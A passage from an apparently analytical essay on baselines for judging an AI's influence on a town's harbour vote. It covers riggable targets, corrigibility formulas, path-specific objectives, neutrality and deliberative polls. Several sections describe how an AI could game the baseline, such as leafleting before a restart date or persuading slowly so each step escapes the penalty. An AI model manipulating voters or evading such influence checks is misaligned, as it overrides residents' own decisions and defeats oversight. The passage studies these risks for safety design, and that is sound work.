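Chance remains too. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for one candidate instead of the other partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and his vote decides the result. They argue that this shouldn't count as a high impact, since any number of small things could have swung such an election. They therefore compare probabilities, using measures such as

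R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

where V_w lists the values that a large set of chosen variables take in world w. The penalty, R, is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any such list. If the only variable is the winner of the harbour vote, and the AI raises the marina's chances from 20% to 50% at the terminal's expense, R is 0.3. An unpredictable breakfast leaves R near zero.

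Probabilities help less when the baseline is the result to aim for. Suppose the terminal would have won in 51% of the possible votes without AI, and the port in 49%. The council can choose the terminal for its tiny lead or let the AI weigh both, but neither method has much claim to produce what the town would have decided.

These difficulties grow with time. The town without the AI would still be recognisable after a year, but after ten it may have a different harbour, different businesses and different people. A family that moved to the town for a job at the terminal may never have come in the no-AI world, so it would have no vote there. Voters who exist in both worlds would have lived with a different waterfront for a decade in the no-AI world. If they were asked there whether to extend the terminal, they would be judging a different terminal, or there might be no terminal to extend.

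Some questions wouldn't arise in the baseline world. Suppose that by the tenth year the AI steers the harbour's tugs, and residents have to decide whether it may do so at night with no pilot on board. A town that never had the system would never have held that vote. Someone could describe the tugs to the town's imaginary residents, but the description would influence their answer, so the designers would need a standard for describing things fairly. The baseline would also no longer be free of AI's influence, since its voters would be answering a question that only the AI's work had raised.

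### Starting again from today

The restart baseline, where the AI produces no output from today on, avoids most of this ageing. Its voters are the town's present residents, who know about the tugs and the fish forecast, and know that the developer's leaflet was false.

As a target, however, it lets in whatever the AI did yesterday. In the notation of Armstrong and colleagues, with h_t as the actual history up to now, the target is

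P(R | restart at h_t) = Σ_h P(h | h_t, silence, ξ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The no-AI target has the same form, but the AI is silent from the start, so the history contains none of its actions. When the AI is silent only from now on, h_t contains every leaflet it has already sent.

This makes the process riggable, because the expected target now depends on the AI's policy. Suppose the council will take the restart baseline on 1 June, so the target depends on which project would win a vote after a summer in which the AI is silent. If the AI also keeps quiet all spring, the marina has a 20% chance of winning and the terminal has an 80% chance. If the AI spends the spring on leaflets, the marina's chance is 70%. The expected target is 0.2 × R_marina + 0.8 × R_terminal under the first policy and 0.7 × R_marina + 0.3 × R_terminal under the second. If the AI expects to score 90 under R_marina and 60 under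 R_terminal, the leaflets raise its expected score from 66 to 81.

Armstrong and colleagues also show that under an unriggable process the expected target is a martingale, meaning that its average value after the next step equals its value now, whatever the agent does. News about the fish can still move the target up or down, but the AI can't choose an action that moves it in a known direction. The leaflets violate this condition, because the marina's expected share of the target rises from 20% to 70% as soon as the AI decides to send them.

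Once June arrives, the AI can no longer affect that year's target, so a single restart rewards it for campaigning before then. If the comparison restarts every day, the AI can't change a day's target through its actions that day, but it can through its earlier actions. An AI that plans ahead has a reason to exploit this, unlike one that maximizes only today's score.

The restart baseline works better as a limit. Like stepwise inaction in the gridworlds, it gives the AI no reason for interference or offsetting. It also needs only a forecast from the present, rather than a reconstruction of years that never happened. If the AI suddenly began campaigning in the week before the vote, the change would be easy to see in a comparison with a week in which it said nothing.

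The baseline with no AI from now on is much weaker against slow persuasion, because each day's shift in opinion becomes part of the next day's baseline. If designers cap the AI's influence at 0.1 percentage points a day, it can still move opinion by 30 points in 300 days, provided the effects last.

### A null policy and the problem of defence

A dispute over how to formalise corrigibility, an AI's openness to correction, tested the choice between these two baselines. Max Harms, who posts online as Raelifin, considers corrigibility a clearer aim than having an AI do what somebody meant, which he regards as underspecified. He proposed scoring an AI's policy, π, by

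corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π_0))

Empowerment measures how much the AI's policy increases people's ability to get what they value through their own actions. V stands for the values of the people the AI answers to, and π_0 is a null policy, under which the AI does nothing. The similarity term, sim, is 1 if the probability distribution over people's values is the same under the AI's policy and π_0, and falls towards 0 as the distributions diverge. It therefore limits how far the policy shifts people's values from what they would be with no AI.

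Harms himself pointed out that this discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome, even by talking about the history of philosophy. A reader added that it also prevents the AI from defending people against manipulation by others, perhaps even when they ask for help. If the developer's false leaflet would have won residents over without the AI, then the AI moves their values away from the baseline by showing them the accounts.

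Harms agreed and strengthened the objection. The AI couldn't supply a general tool, such as a fortress, that people might use to keep manipulators out. In the extreme case, it might manipulate people on behalf of whoever would have manipulated them without it. He had already described a related problem that arises over longer periods. People with an AI that does nothing would probably switch it off and build another, and if the new one would have changed their values, the formula pushes the real AI to produce the same change. He called his formula obviously inadequate.

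He nevertheless suggested a partial repair, applying the counterfactual to a single time step. Suppose a quantum coin gives the AI a tiny chance of freezing each minute. The designers compare people's values with what they would be if the AI had frozen for this one minute. An AI that builds a fortress on request passes this test easily, because a minute's pause in building hardly affects what anyone values. The fortress may still change its owner's values a great deal over several years, even though no single minute changes them much.

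The repair answers the objection about defence and also allows for ordinary teaching. But it does so by making each individual action look unimportant, which helps a slow campaign just as much. Harms gives exp(−D) as an example of a similarity measure, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For small shifts, D grows with the square of the shift. If the AI raises the chance that the town favours the marina from 50% to 80% in one step, D is about 0.2 and similarity falls to about 0.8. If it makes the same change in 300 equal steps, the values of D add up to less than 0.001. Smaller steps reduce the total further, so a slow enough campaign incurs almost no penalty.

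With a longer silence as the baseline, the measure would count more of the campaign as influence, but also more of the fortress. If the AI is compared with a year of silence, the original objection applies again in full. No length of silence can separate the two cases, because the measure records only how far people's values move, not why they move.

Another commenter, Seth Herd, thought the AI could do what people currently want. If they want to be informed but protected from manipulation, it should find out what balance they prefer and keep to it. Harms replied with the example of a man who wishes on Monday that he would want to exercise on Tuesday, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his brain. An AI that serves his wishes might rearrange it anyway, whereas a corrigible one would follow his instructions. Herd answered that the AI should ask him. For the town, that would mean voting on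 what kinds of influence residents accept, before the AI can affect the answer.

Harms later abandoned the formula because he found that its measure of power could reward an AI for making the world worse by almost everyone's standards. That flaw is in the empowerment term, so fixing it would not solve the problem with the null policy.

Another suggestion in the exchange was to stop using silence as the standard. An AI asked to teach someone philosophy would instead influence them about as much as typical ways of teaching it do, and would avoid unusual ways. Harms worried that an AI allowed this much influence might use it for a deal with a propagandist who pays for access to people's minds. The commenter agreed that both the kind and the amount of influence would have to be ordinary. An AI held to that standard could show residents the accounts and the fish forecast, but somebody would have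 to define ordinary, even-handed teaching about a harbour.

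## A world where AI only informs, and does so neutrally

In the neutral-AI baseline, the imagined town has an even-handed AI teacher for the year before the vote. The AI is neutral if the way it presents facts and arguments doesn't depend on which answer they support. A default policy needs a more specific definition than this.

### Only informing, or acting as well

The council's AI has two jobs, talking to residents and running the harbour, so there are two ways to imagine it as neutral. In the inform-only version, it talks to residents but never signs a contract or steers a tug, or does any other work. In the neutral-influence version, it does all its actual work, and the only change is that its influence on opinion is neutral.

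The two versions give the same result for a first vote, held before any work has started. They differ once the AI has changed the town. If it runs a trial ferry for a summer, residents in the neutral-influence world have ridden the ferry and know whether it makes them seasick, while those in the inform-only world have only read about ferries.

Both versions can handle questions that the no-AI baseline cannot, such as whether AI-steered tugs may work at night without a pilot. In the neutral-influence world, residents have watched those tugs for ten years, and the AI has told them about the near misses as well as the savings. Even in the inform-only world, an AI describes the tugs to them fairly. Both versions can also take account of the wind company's offer in May, which a frozen ballot could not record.

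The neutral-influence version has a drawback, because its voters live with whatever the AI has already built. If the AI has moored its tugs for ten years where the fishing boats used to land, that will have affected how people feel about fishing, even if the AI talks about it fairly.

### Cutting the path through opinion

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) provides mathematics close to the neutral-influence version. It divides the world into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. A part is delicate if designers can't easily say what would be good for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. The paper's examples include people's political beliefs. In the town, S would include the quays, the tugs and the budget, and Z would be what residents think.

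They then draw a diagram with arrows for what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control some part of the world if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that part, to its reward. For the town's AI, one such chain runs from a leaflet to opinion, then to the vote and the score. To break it, Farquhar and colleagues score each action as

score(a) = U(a, π, Z_ā)

where a is the action, π is how the agent expects to behave afterwards, and Z_ā is the course the delicate part would have taken under a default action, ā. Everything else responds to what the agent really does. For a neutral-AI baseline, the default would be to inform neutrally.

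One experiment tested this on an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in for the 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing them gains it nothing and it goes the long way. When the path-specific agent has a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes knocks the person in by accident, and then takes the short way because the path is actually clear.

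An AI built like this would treat opinion the same way. Each decision starts from the town as it is now, as in the restart baseline. But the AI gains nothing by campaigning early, because the calculation holds future opinion to its default course. It would still act on the effects of past influence. If a badly worded leaflet swung the town towards the marina in March, the AI would take that swing as given in April.

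The method is hard to apply to the harbour. Farquhar and colleagues cut every path from the agent's action to the delicate part, including those that run through S, so residents in the calculation don't react to the real trial ferry or to dredging that keeps them awake. If the designers leave those paths open, the AI can again steer the residents, for example by scheduling the noisiest dredging beside the fishing quay in August. The designers could write a standard programme of works into the default to give the imagined residents something to react to, but the residents would then be reacting to that programme and not to the tugs the AI actually bought.

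An AI can also influence people without having an incentive to. In a second experiment, simulated users became more interested in whatever articles a recommender showed them. Path-specific scoring slowed this change with little loss of accuracy, but even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' tastes somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only where the delicate part is stable, meaning that undirected action is unlikely to harm it. An AI with no stake in the harbour might still answer a thousand questions about the marina because it is new, and so make it the best-known option. The baseline therefore has to specify what neutral informing involves, beyond having no motive to influence people.

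### What the designers have to decide

Whoever writes the default policy has to choose which facts the AI mentions, in what order and in whose words. They also have to decide how much space to give a small minority's views, and whether the AI should speak before anyone asks.

Order is the easiest of these to handle. The AI can shuffle the options so that each comes first for a third of the residents, and any advantage from being first will roughly cancel out in the count. Shuffling doesn't help with selection. The engineers' reports contain far more than anybody will read, and how much a fact matters depends on what a resident cares about. Someone worried about jobs needs the ferry company's staffing plan, while someone who walks her dog on the quay needs the drawing that shows where the fence goes.

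Neutral framing is harder still, because even a bare fact can favor one side. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools. An AI that replies with the current percentage has stated only a fact, but the user may take it as an endorsement of that figure. Similarly, if the AI tells residents what the council now spends on the fishing port, some will take the figure as the normal amount and others will see it as a subsidy.

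Suppose also that 3% of residents want to remove the quays and let the salt marsh return. Giving their proposal a quarter of every summary makes it look like a serious contender, but leaving it out keeps it from ever becoming one.

Whether a neutral AI volunteers information can be enough to decide the vote. In the original harbour story, the AI told residents, unprompted, about the forecast in the marine survey's appendix, and the port won. Hardly anyone would think to ask whether a marine survey has an appendix, so if the AI only answered questions, residents wouldn't learn of the forecast and the ferry terminal would win.

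Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is impossible in theory as well as in practice. Neutrality already affirms particular values, such as tolerance. A moderate position halfway between left and right is still a political position. Doing nothing favours whichever side is stronger. Nobody could confirm that an AI was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and a decision-maker's intent can't be fully known. Models also learn from data that people wrote and selected, and their answers vary by chance, so a model that is balanced on average can still lean to one side in a given conversation.

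Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree, so designers can still pursue it, and they describe eight ways to approximate it. In the harbour case, these would produce quite different baseline worlds.

| Approximation | What the AI does | Likely effect on the harbour baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Residents rely on other sources, much as in the no-AI world |
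| Avoidance | Offers a related fact instead of an answer | Residents learn a little, and may read a preference into the fact |
| Reasonable pluralism | Sets out every reasonable view | Residents learn most, if they read it all |
| Output transparency | Gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The slant may still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | Treats similar questions and users alike | Everyone gets the same slant, if there is one |
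| Reflective neutrality | Mirrors each user's own leaning | Existing opinions harden |
| System transparency | Comes with a published account of its overall biases | Careful residents can allow for them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Competes with systems that lean other ways | The result depends on which systems people use |

Reasonable pluralism fits the idea of a neutral teacher best, but somebody has to say which views are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues take the phrase from John Rawls, who deliberately left this vague. They asked several models about statements drawn from the UN Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought deserved a direct answer. GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet laid out several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers. Which model was being neutral depends on whether human rights are an open question. The researchers judged the models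 against their own view of the right approach, which they call subjective.

### What information does to opinion

Facts persuade, so a designer might not avoid these choices by having the AI supply plenty of facts and leave the arguing to others. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They told the models to argue for a set position, and randomly assigned each one a strategy such as storytelling, moral reframing or presenting facts and evidence. The facts strategy worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

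Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that average held in the town, an AI that gave residents ten more claims for the marina than for the port would move opinion roughly three points toward the marina, even if all the claims were true. The figure comes from models that were arguing for one side, so it may overstate the effect of a mixed summary. Designers would still have to decide how many facts to give for each side. They could give equal numbers, but there may be more to say about one option than the other.

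Pressing a model for more facts also made its claims less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made it more persuasive, since a model told to make things up was no more convincing. Residents probably couldn't spot the false claims themselves. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

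The findings are less worrying when people set out to learn something. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 people just after the UK's 2024 election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. In experiments, another 2,858 people researched topics such as immigration and climate policy. Using a chatbot increased their belief in true statements and reduced their belief in false ones about as much as searching the web did. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, likewise found that ChatGPT users in two US experiments learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people using Google.

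This suggests that a neutral AI would leave the town better informed than if the AI said nothing, and that the neutral-AI world may be more like a no-AI world with good search engines than one might expect. The two worlds would differ mainly because the AI would inform residents who would never have searched, or tell residents facts they would not have known to look for.

Luettgau and colleagues also found that researching a topic moved people towards progressive statements and away from conservative ones, and did so equally with a chatbot and with a search engine. The evidence on those topics may have favoured one side, or the available sources may have. Either way, a process with no obvious bias shifted opinion in one direction, so designers can't test for neutrality by checking that average opinion stayed the same. When the researchers told some chatbots to push a randomly chosen view,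 these changed people's beliefs no more than an ordinary chatbot did. That is hard to reconcile with the large effects in the persuasion experiments. One possible reason is that these participants asked the questions, while Hackenburg and colleagues' models led the conversation. If so, an AI that waits for questions would be less useful but also safer.

### Deliberative polls as a standard

Political scientists have spent decades trying to inform people about a decision without steering them. James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988, and organisers have since held more than 150 in over 50 countries. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers first survey a random, representative sample of the public. They then send participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together, usually for a weekend. Participants discuss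 the issue in small groups with trained moderators, and each group works out questions. According to Fishkin and Luskin, competing experts and politicians then answer those questions in front of everyone. At the end, participants answer the original survey again.

The lab interprets the change as showing what the public would conclude if it had the chance to become better informed and more engaged. This is the same kind of counterfactual as the neutral-AI baseline, except that people supply the information and a sample of the public actually goes through the process.

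One poll closely resembles the harbour decision. In 2009, residents of Poznań in Poland considered who should run the city's football stadium after the 2012 European Championship. Before deliberating, 35% favoured a municipal sports agency, 28% a private operator and 20% the football club. Afterwards, 48% favoured the private operator, and 16% each favoured the agency and the club. Freezing opinion before the deliberation would therefore have given the stadium to the agency instead of the private operator, which led once residents were informed.

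*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for AI. By that standard, described in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt), an AI's influence on a person should resemble the influence of a deliberative poll on the same topic. People who disagree about where opinion should end up may still agree that this is a fair way to get there.

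The study used 65 policy proposals from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, which had 2,460 participants in total. The proposals covered twelve topics, six on US policy, such as taxes, voting rules and energy, and six on how chatbots should behave. The study then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to a topic and one of six models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest chatted with it about travel. The model acted as a discussion partner and was not instructed to persuade. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation, and the discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

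About 44% of those who discussed a topic said the conversation had changed their views. Support for proposals tended to move in the same direction in the AI conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. This association was statistically significant for the US policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), but absent among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), so merely chatting with an AI doesn't explain it. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although participants liked some of them much better than others.

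The conversations differed from the polls in what they did to disagreement.

| Change on the 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 on US policy, +0.10 on chatbots |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The rise in spread was statistically significant, but its difference from the control group narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), so some of it may have come from answering the questions twice. The change in the partisan gap was indistinguishable from zero, whereas the polls had clearly narrowed it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear. The results may also differ because a poll makes people sit down with neighbours who disagree, which a private conversation does not.

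When a town votes, the spread of opinion could matter as much as the average. Suppose 60 residents rate the ferry terminal at 4 out of 10 and 40 rate it at 9. The average is 6, but the terminal loses by 60 votes to 40. If a weekend of discussion brings everybody to 6, the average stays the same and the terminal wins unanimously. An AI could therefore match a deliberative poll's average shift on a proposal and still produce a different winner. A significant association across many proposals is also weaker than agreement on each one. DeliberationBench gives good evidence that these models were not pushing opinion in some direction of their own, but it can't confirm the result of a close vote on a single harbour.

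Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and they have no completely neutral standpoint from which to choose. The standard comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data come from Americans. Polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out topics such as immigration where the facts had changed. Sometimes an AI might do better than a poll, for instance by telling people something the briefing missed, and the benchmark would then count that advantage as a fault.

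A model could also push people in the approved direction with bad arguments. For such reasons, they don't want developers to train models to score well on the measure. Kroner Dale and colleagues say a perfect correlation is not the goal, but a zero or negative one should prompt an investigation. In the harbour example, the objection to training on the measure also rules out rewarding the council's AI for moving the rest of the town to the result of a deliberative poll, because the AI would be campaigning again, this time for the option that won the poll.

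### Knowing more, and being wiser

Treating an informed choice as somebody's real will is an old idea in ethics, and it can be taken much further than a year of fair summaries. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who must choose between two boxes. He wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without getting him what he wanted. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Residents who vote for the ferry terminal because they think the fish are gone for good may be in the same position.

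Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should begin from humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together, wherever those wishes agree. The neutral-AI baseline only gives people more knowledge and however much thinking and talking fits into a year. It also keeps the town's ordinary vote, whereas under Yudkowsky's proposal a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might override a weak, confused one among 60%.

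Yudkowsky measures an extrapolation by its distance from the actual person. The distance is short if Fred would readily agree once somebody explained, and long if he would find his own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks people should rarely extrapolate beyond a short distance on each other's behalf. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his actual view stands.

Designers can check the AI's actual behaviour against its behaviour in this baseline. An AI that uses the baseline only as a target is like a helper who slips the diamond into box A without telling Fred. The town gets the harbour its informed self would have chosen but never learns why. The AI could instead inform the actual residents neutrally, as it does in the baseline. Apart from chance, the actual vote would then match the hypothetical one, and nobody would need to overrule a ballot. The town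 can't make the no-AI baseline real in this way without giving up the AI.

Philosophers have tested the underlying idea mostly as a theory of what is good for a person. On full-information theories, something is good for you if you would want it for yourself once you fully understood your situation and the lives open to you. Rosati (1995) calls these "Ideal Advisor" accounts and traces them through Henry Sidgwick, Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. Loeb (1995) explains that they appeal because they combine two plausible ideas, that a person's good must have something to do with what moves her, and that what moves her is a better guide when she understands the facts.

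In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. One of his objections is that a person's outlook changes as she learns, so her informed self may give different advice at different times, and the theory needs a reason to prefer one piece of advice over the others. Another is that an advisor would have to know two lives from the inside to compare them fully, but part of living some lives is not knowing the alternatives. For example, someone who has already experienced other lives cannot know what it is like to be a woman who has crewed a fishing boat since she was sixteen and never considered anything else. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying worry that the limits these theories remove help to shape how people value anything at all.

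Rosati also questions the authority of a better-informed self. According to Norlin (1995), a review of her article, she first argues that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. Enough information could turn someone into a person with different concerns, and the original person might ask why that stranger's advice should count. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates this gap with a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief and a computer scientist who wants to know how a large random pattern in a mathematical game will end up. Teaching the hunter-gatherer what the computer scientist knows might just replace what he wanted, rather than reveal what he had wanted all along.

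Most of the good replies to this objection work better for a harbour than for a whole life. The town only has to understand three plans for a waterfront, not compare every life its residents could lead, and much of the information it lacks is of the diamond-in-the-box kind. Railton's version also weakens Rosati's objection, because the test is what your informed self would want your actual self to want. An informed resident who has come to love naval architecture could still recommend the port to a neighbour who hasn't. If different informed selves recommend different options, the options may be about equally good, and the town can treat the result as a tie.

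A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* distinguishes full-information theories, which define a person's good, from coherent extrapolated volition, which only tries to approximate it. An objection that defeats a definition may therefore leave an approximation usable. The same reasoning applies to the neutral-AI baseline as long as its designers treat the baseline vote as a guide to what the town wants, rather than as the definition of the town's will.

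The replies are weaker when the baseline covers a longer period. After one year of fair summaries, the imagined residents are recognisably the real ones, only better informed, but after twenty years of daily tutoring they may have different ambitions and different friends. Rosati's question then arises again, so a council that uses this baseline has a reason to keep the period short.

### Whoever defines neutral may pick the winner

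Suppose the council asks three consultants to write the neutral default policy. The first tells the AI to answer questions accurately and never to raise a subject itself. The forecast stays in its appendix, and the ferry terminal wins. The second tells the AI to volunteer any finding that the engineers mark as important, so residents hear about the fish and the port wins. The third tells it to give every option equal space. Residents already know the case for the port well, and the ferry needs little explanation, so nearly everything new they learn is about the marina, which could put it ahead.

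Each consultant could defend their policy in good faith, and each policy passes the formal test for a default. That test protects the vote from the AI's influence but not from the influence of whoever writes its instructions. A council short of tax revenue might choose the third consultant's policy because it prefers the resulting report. The company that supplies the AI could also influence the vote. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if both sides of a contest have equally capable systems, the firms that build them could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

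Asking residents to decide what counts as neutral doesn't fully solve the problem. Fisher and colleagues consider letting users choose the responses they prefer, and note that this introduces the majority's bias. If most residents start out in favour of the port, they may see an answer that favours it as balanced.

Deliberative polls suggest that it would be better to involve the rival camps directly. The fishing families, the ferry company and the marina's developer could each read the briefing and challenge anything false or missing before the AI uses it. They won't agree on everything, but a summary that all three can tolerate is harder to rig than one the council wrote alone. The council should also settle the policy before anyone estimates how the town would vote under it. Once people know that one definition of neutral leads to the port and another to the marina, they will argue about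 the harbour instead of the definition.

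## Estimating a vote that never took place

Under every baseline except frozen opinion, the votes that should decide the harbour are votes nobody cast, so somebody has to infer them. Sekhon, in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, treats this kind of inference as a problem of missing data. Each voter i has two possible outcomes, Y_i1 with some influence and Y_i0 without it, and the effect of the influence on that voter is

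τ_i = Y_i1 − Y_i0

Nobody can observe both terms for the same resident, because a resident can't spend the same year with the AI and without it. The no-AI baseline consists of the missing Y_i0 values. A neutral AI would produce another outcome for each resident, which is also missing unless the council's AI is neutral.

Researchers have several ways to fill the gaps, and each suits a different baseline.

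| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Baseline it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of an informed electorate | A survey of residents' votes, knowledge and background | The vote if everyone were well informed | Neutral AI |
| Comparison group | Votes of residents who never used the AI | The vote without direct contact with it | No AI |
| Withdrawal | Votes of residents who have stopped using the AI | The vote after a period of silence | Restart |
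| Simulated drift | Records of what people saw and chose | Preferences under a different system | No AI or restart |
| Trend projection | Polls from before deployment | The old trend, continued | No AI |
| Simulated citizens | A language model and descriptions of residents | Invented votes or debates | Any of them, in principle |

### Giving every voter the same knowledge

The best-known attempt to estimate how an informed electorate would have voted is Bartels's 1996 study "Uninformed Votes", which he summarises in *How smart is the American voter?* The study covers the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. After each election, a national survey recorded people's votes and backgrounds, and interviewers rated how well informed each person seemed on a five-point scale. Bartels fitted a statistical model of how votes varied with knowledge among people of similar background. He then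 used it to predict how each respondent would have voted with the same background but full information, and added up the predictions to get a new election result.

People's actual choices fell about halfway between these informed votes and coin tosses. On average, full information would have changed a person's probability of voting for a given candidate by about ten percentage points. Many of these changes would have cancelled out in the national total, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with an informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

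Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, made the same kind of comparison for policy questions, which are closer to a decision about a harbour. He used surveys from 1988 and 1992 and found that opinion polls often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society, partly because people know little about politics and partly because some groups know much less than others.

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a town of 1,000 voters choosing between the port and the ferry terminal. These figures are invented.

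| Group | Well informed | Poorly informed |
|---|---|---|
| Older residents | 200 people, 70% for the port | 400 people, 40% for the port |
| Younger residents | 100 people, 40% for the port | 300 people, 30% for the port |

The port gets 430 actual votes and loses. To estimate the informed vote, the model applies the 70% figure to all 600 older residents and the 40% figure to all 400 younger ones. In this estimate, the port gets 580 votes and wins.

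This assumes that well-informed and poorly informed people in the same group differ only in what they know. But perhaps the older residents who read the engineers' reports did so because they own boats, and would have favoured the port anyway. If reading the reports would raise support for the port among the other older residents only from 40% to 45%, the port gets 480 votes and the ferry terminal wins after all.

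Sekhon doubts that the assumption held for Bartels's voters. Bartels's model included demographic facts such as age, income, religion and union membership, but left out party loyalty and ideology because these may result from what people know. Without them it predicted many votes badly, and when Sekhon re-estimated it with a method that gives less weight to badly predicted votes, the effect of information disappeared. The effect also disappeared when he added party loyalty and ideology to the original model. This second result is weaker evidence, because if knowledge changes votes by changing party loyalty, holding party loyalty fixed would hide the effect.

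Sekhon's method follows the same people over time. He matched American voters who became better or worse informed during a campaign with similar voters who didn't. The two groups' voting intentions differed in September but not by election day. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference lasted until the vote. Sekhon attributes the contrast to established parties, interest groups and opinion polls, which give poorly informed people in older democracies enough cues to vote as better-informed people do. A one-off vote about a harbour may have few such cues, so the Mexican result could be the better guide to the town, although an endorsement from the fishing families might partly make up for this.

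This method has a further problem if the council wants to use it for the neutral-AI baseline. The model can only estimate how people would vote if they knew as much as the best-informed residents in the survey. If none of those residents has read the fish forecast in the marine survey's appendix, its estimate would be a confident "informed" vote for the ferry terminal, even though the port wins under a neutral AI that volunteers the forecast.

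Sekhon also distinguishes how one voter, Jane, would have voted with better information from who would have won if everybody had been well informed. He thinks data can answer the first question but not the second, because candidates, newspapers and campaigners would all behave differently towards an informed public. In the town, the ferry company would presumably have written a different brochure. Knowledge can also change who votes. In simulations of four US elections, better-informed citizens mostly turned out more and held more firmly to their existing leanings. The net shift of votes between parties was small, but the extra turnout helped the Democratic candidate in two of the four.

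### People who never used the system

A council could avoid modelling knowledge by keeping some residents away from the AI and seeing how they vote. Twitter, now X, kept a similar comparison group for years. When it introduced an algorithm in 2016 to choose and order the posts in people's feeds, it left out a random 1% of its users worldwide, who kept seeing posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily users, with a sample of users who had the algorithm.

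They measured how many people in each group saw posts by politicians. In six of the seven countries they studied, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, it increased the reach of Liberal politicians' posts by 43% and that of Conservatives' posts by 167%. This is good evidence of what the algorithm showed people, but the experiment didn't measure what those people came to think.

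The control group also wasn't living in a world without the algorithm, because its members saw posts shared by people whose own feeds the algorithm had arranged. Statisticians call this interference between units (not the same as an AI interfering to stay near a baseline), and it breaks the usual assumption that treating one person has no effect on another. Huszár and colleagues expect that it made the two groups more alike and that their figures therefore understate the algorithm's effect.

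Suppose that 30% of residents would support the marina in a town without the AI. With the AI, support rises to 45% among its users and to 40% in the comparison group, who never use it but drink in the same pubs as people who do. The AI has shifted its users by 15 points and the comparison group by ten, but a council that used the comparison group as its baseline would estimate a shift of only five points. The comparison group is closer to the no-AI baseline than the rest of the town is, but the more people around them use the AI, the less they resemble a town that never had it. They also read a newspaper whose reporters may use AI, and vote on plans that developers may have drafted with it. Comparing whole towns instead of individuals would reduce the influence of neighbours who use the AI, but not the influence of AI on the newspaper and the plans.

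A council that has already given everybody the AI might try switching it off for some people, but a recent experiment on X suggests that this doesn't measure how they would have voted if they had never had it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023 in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

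Switching the algorithm on moved those people's opinions in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their party loyalty didn't change. Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following these accounts after switching it off, which likely explains the difference.

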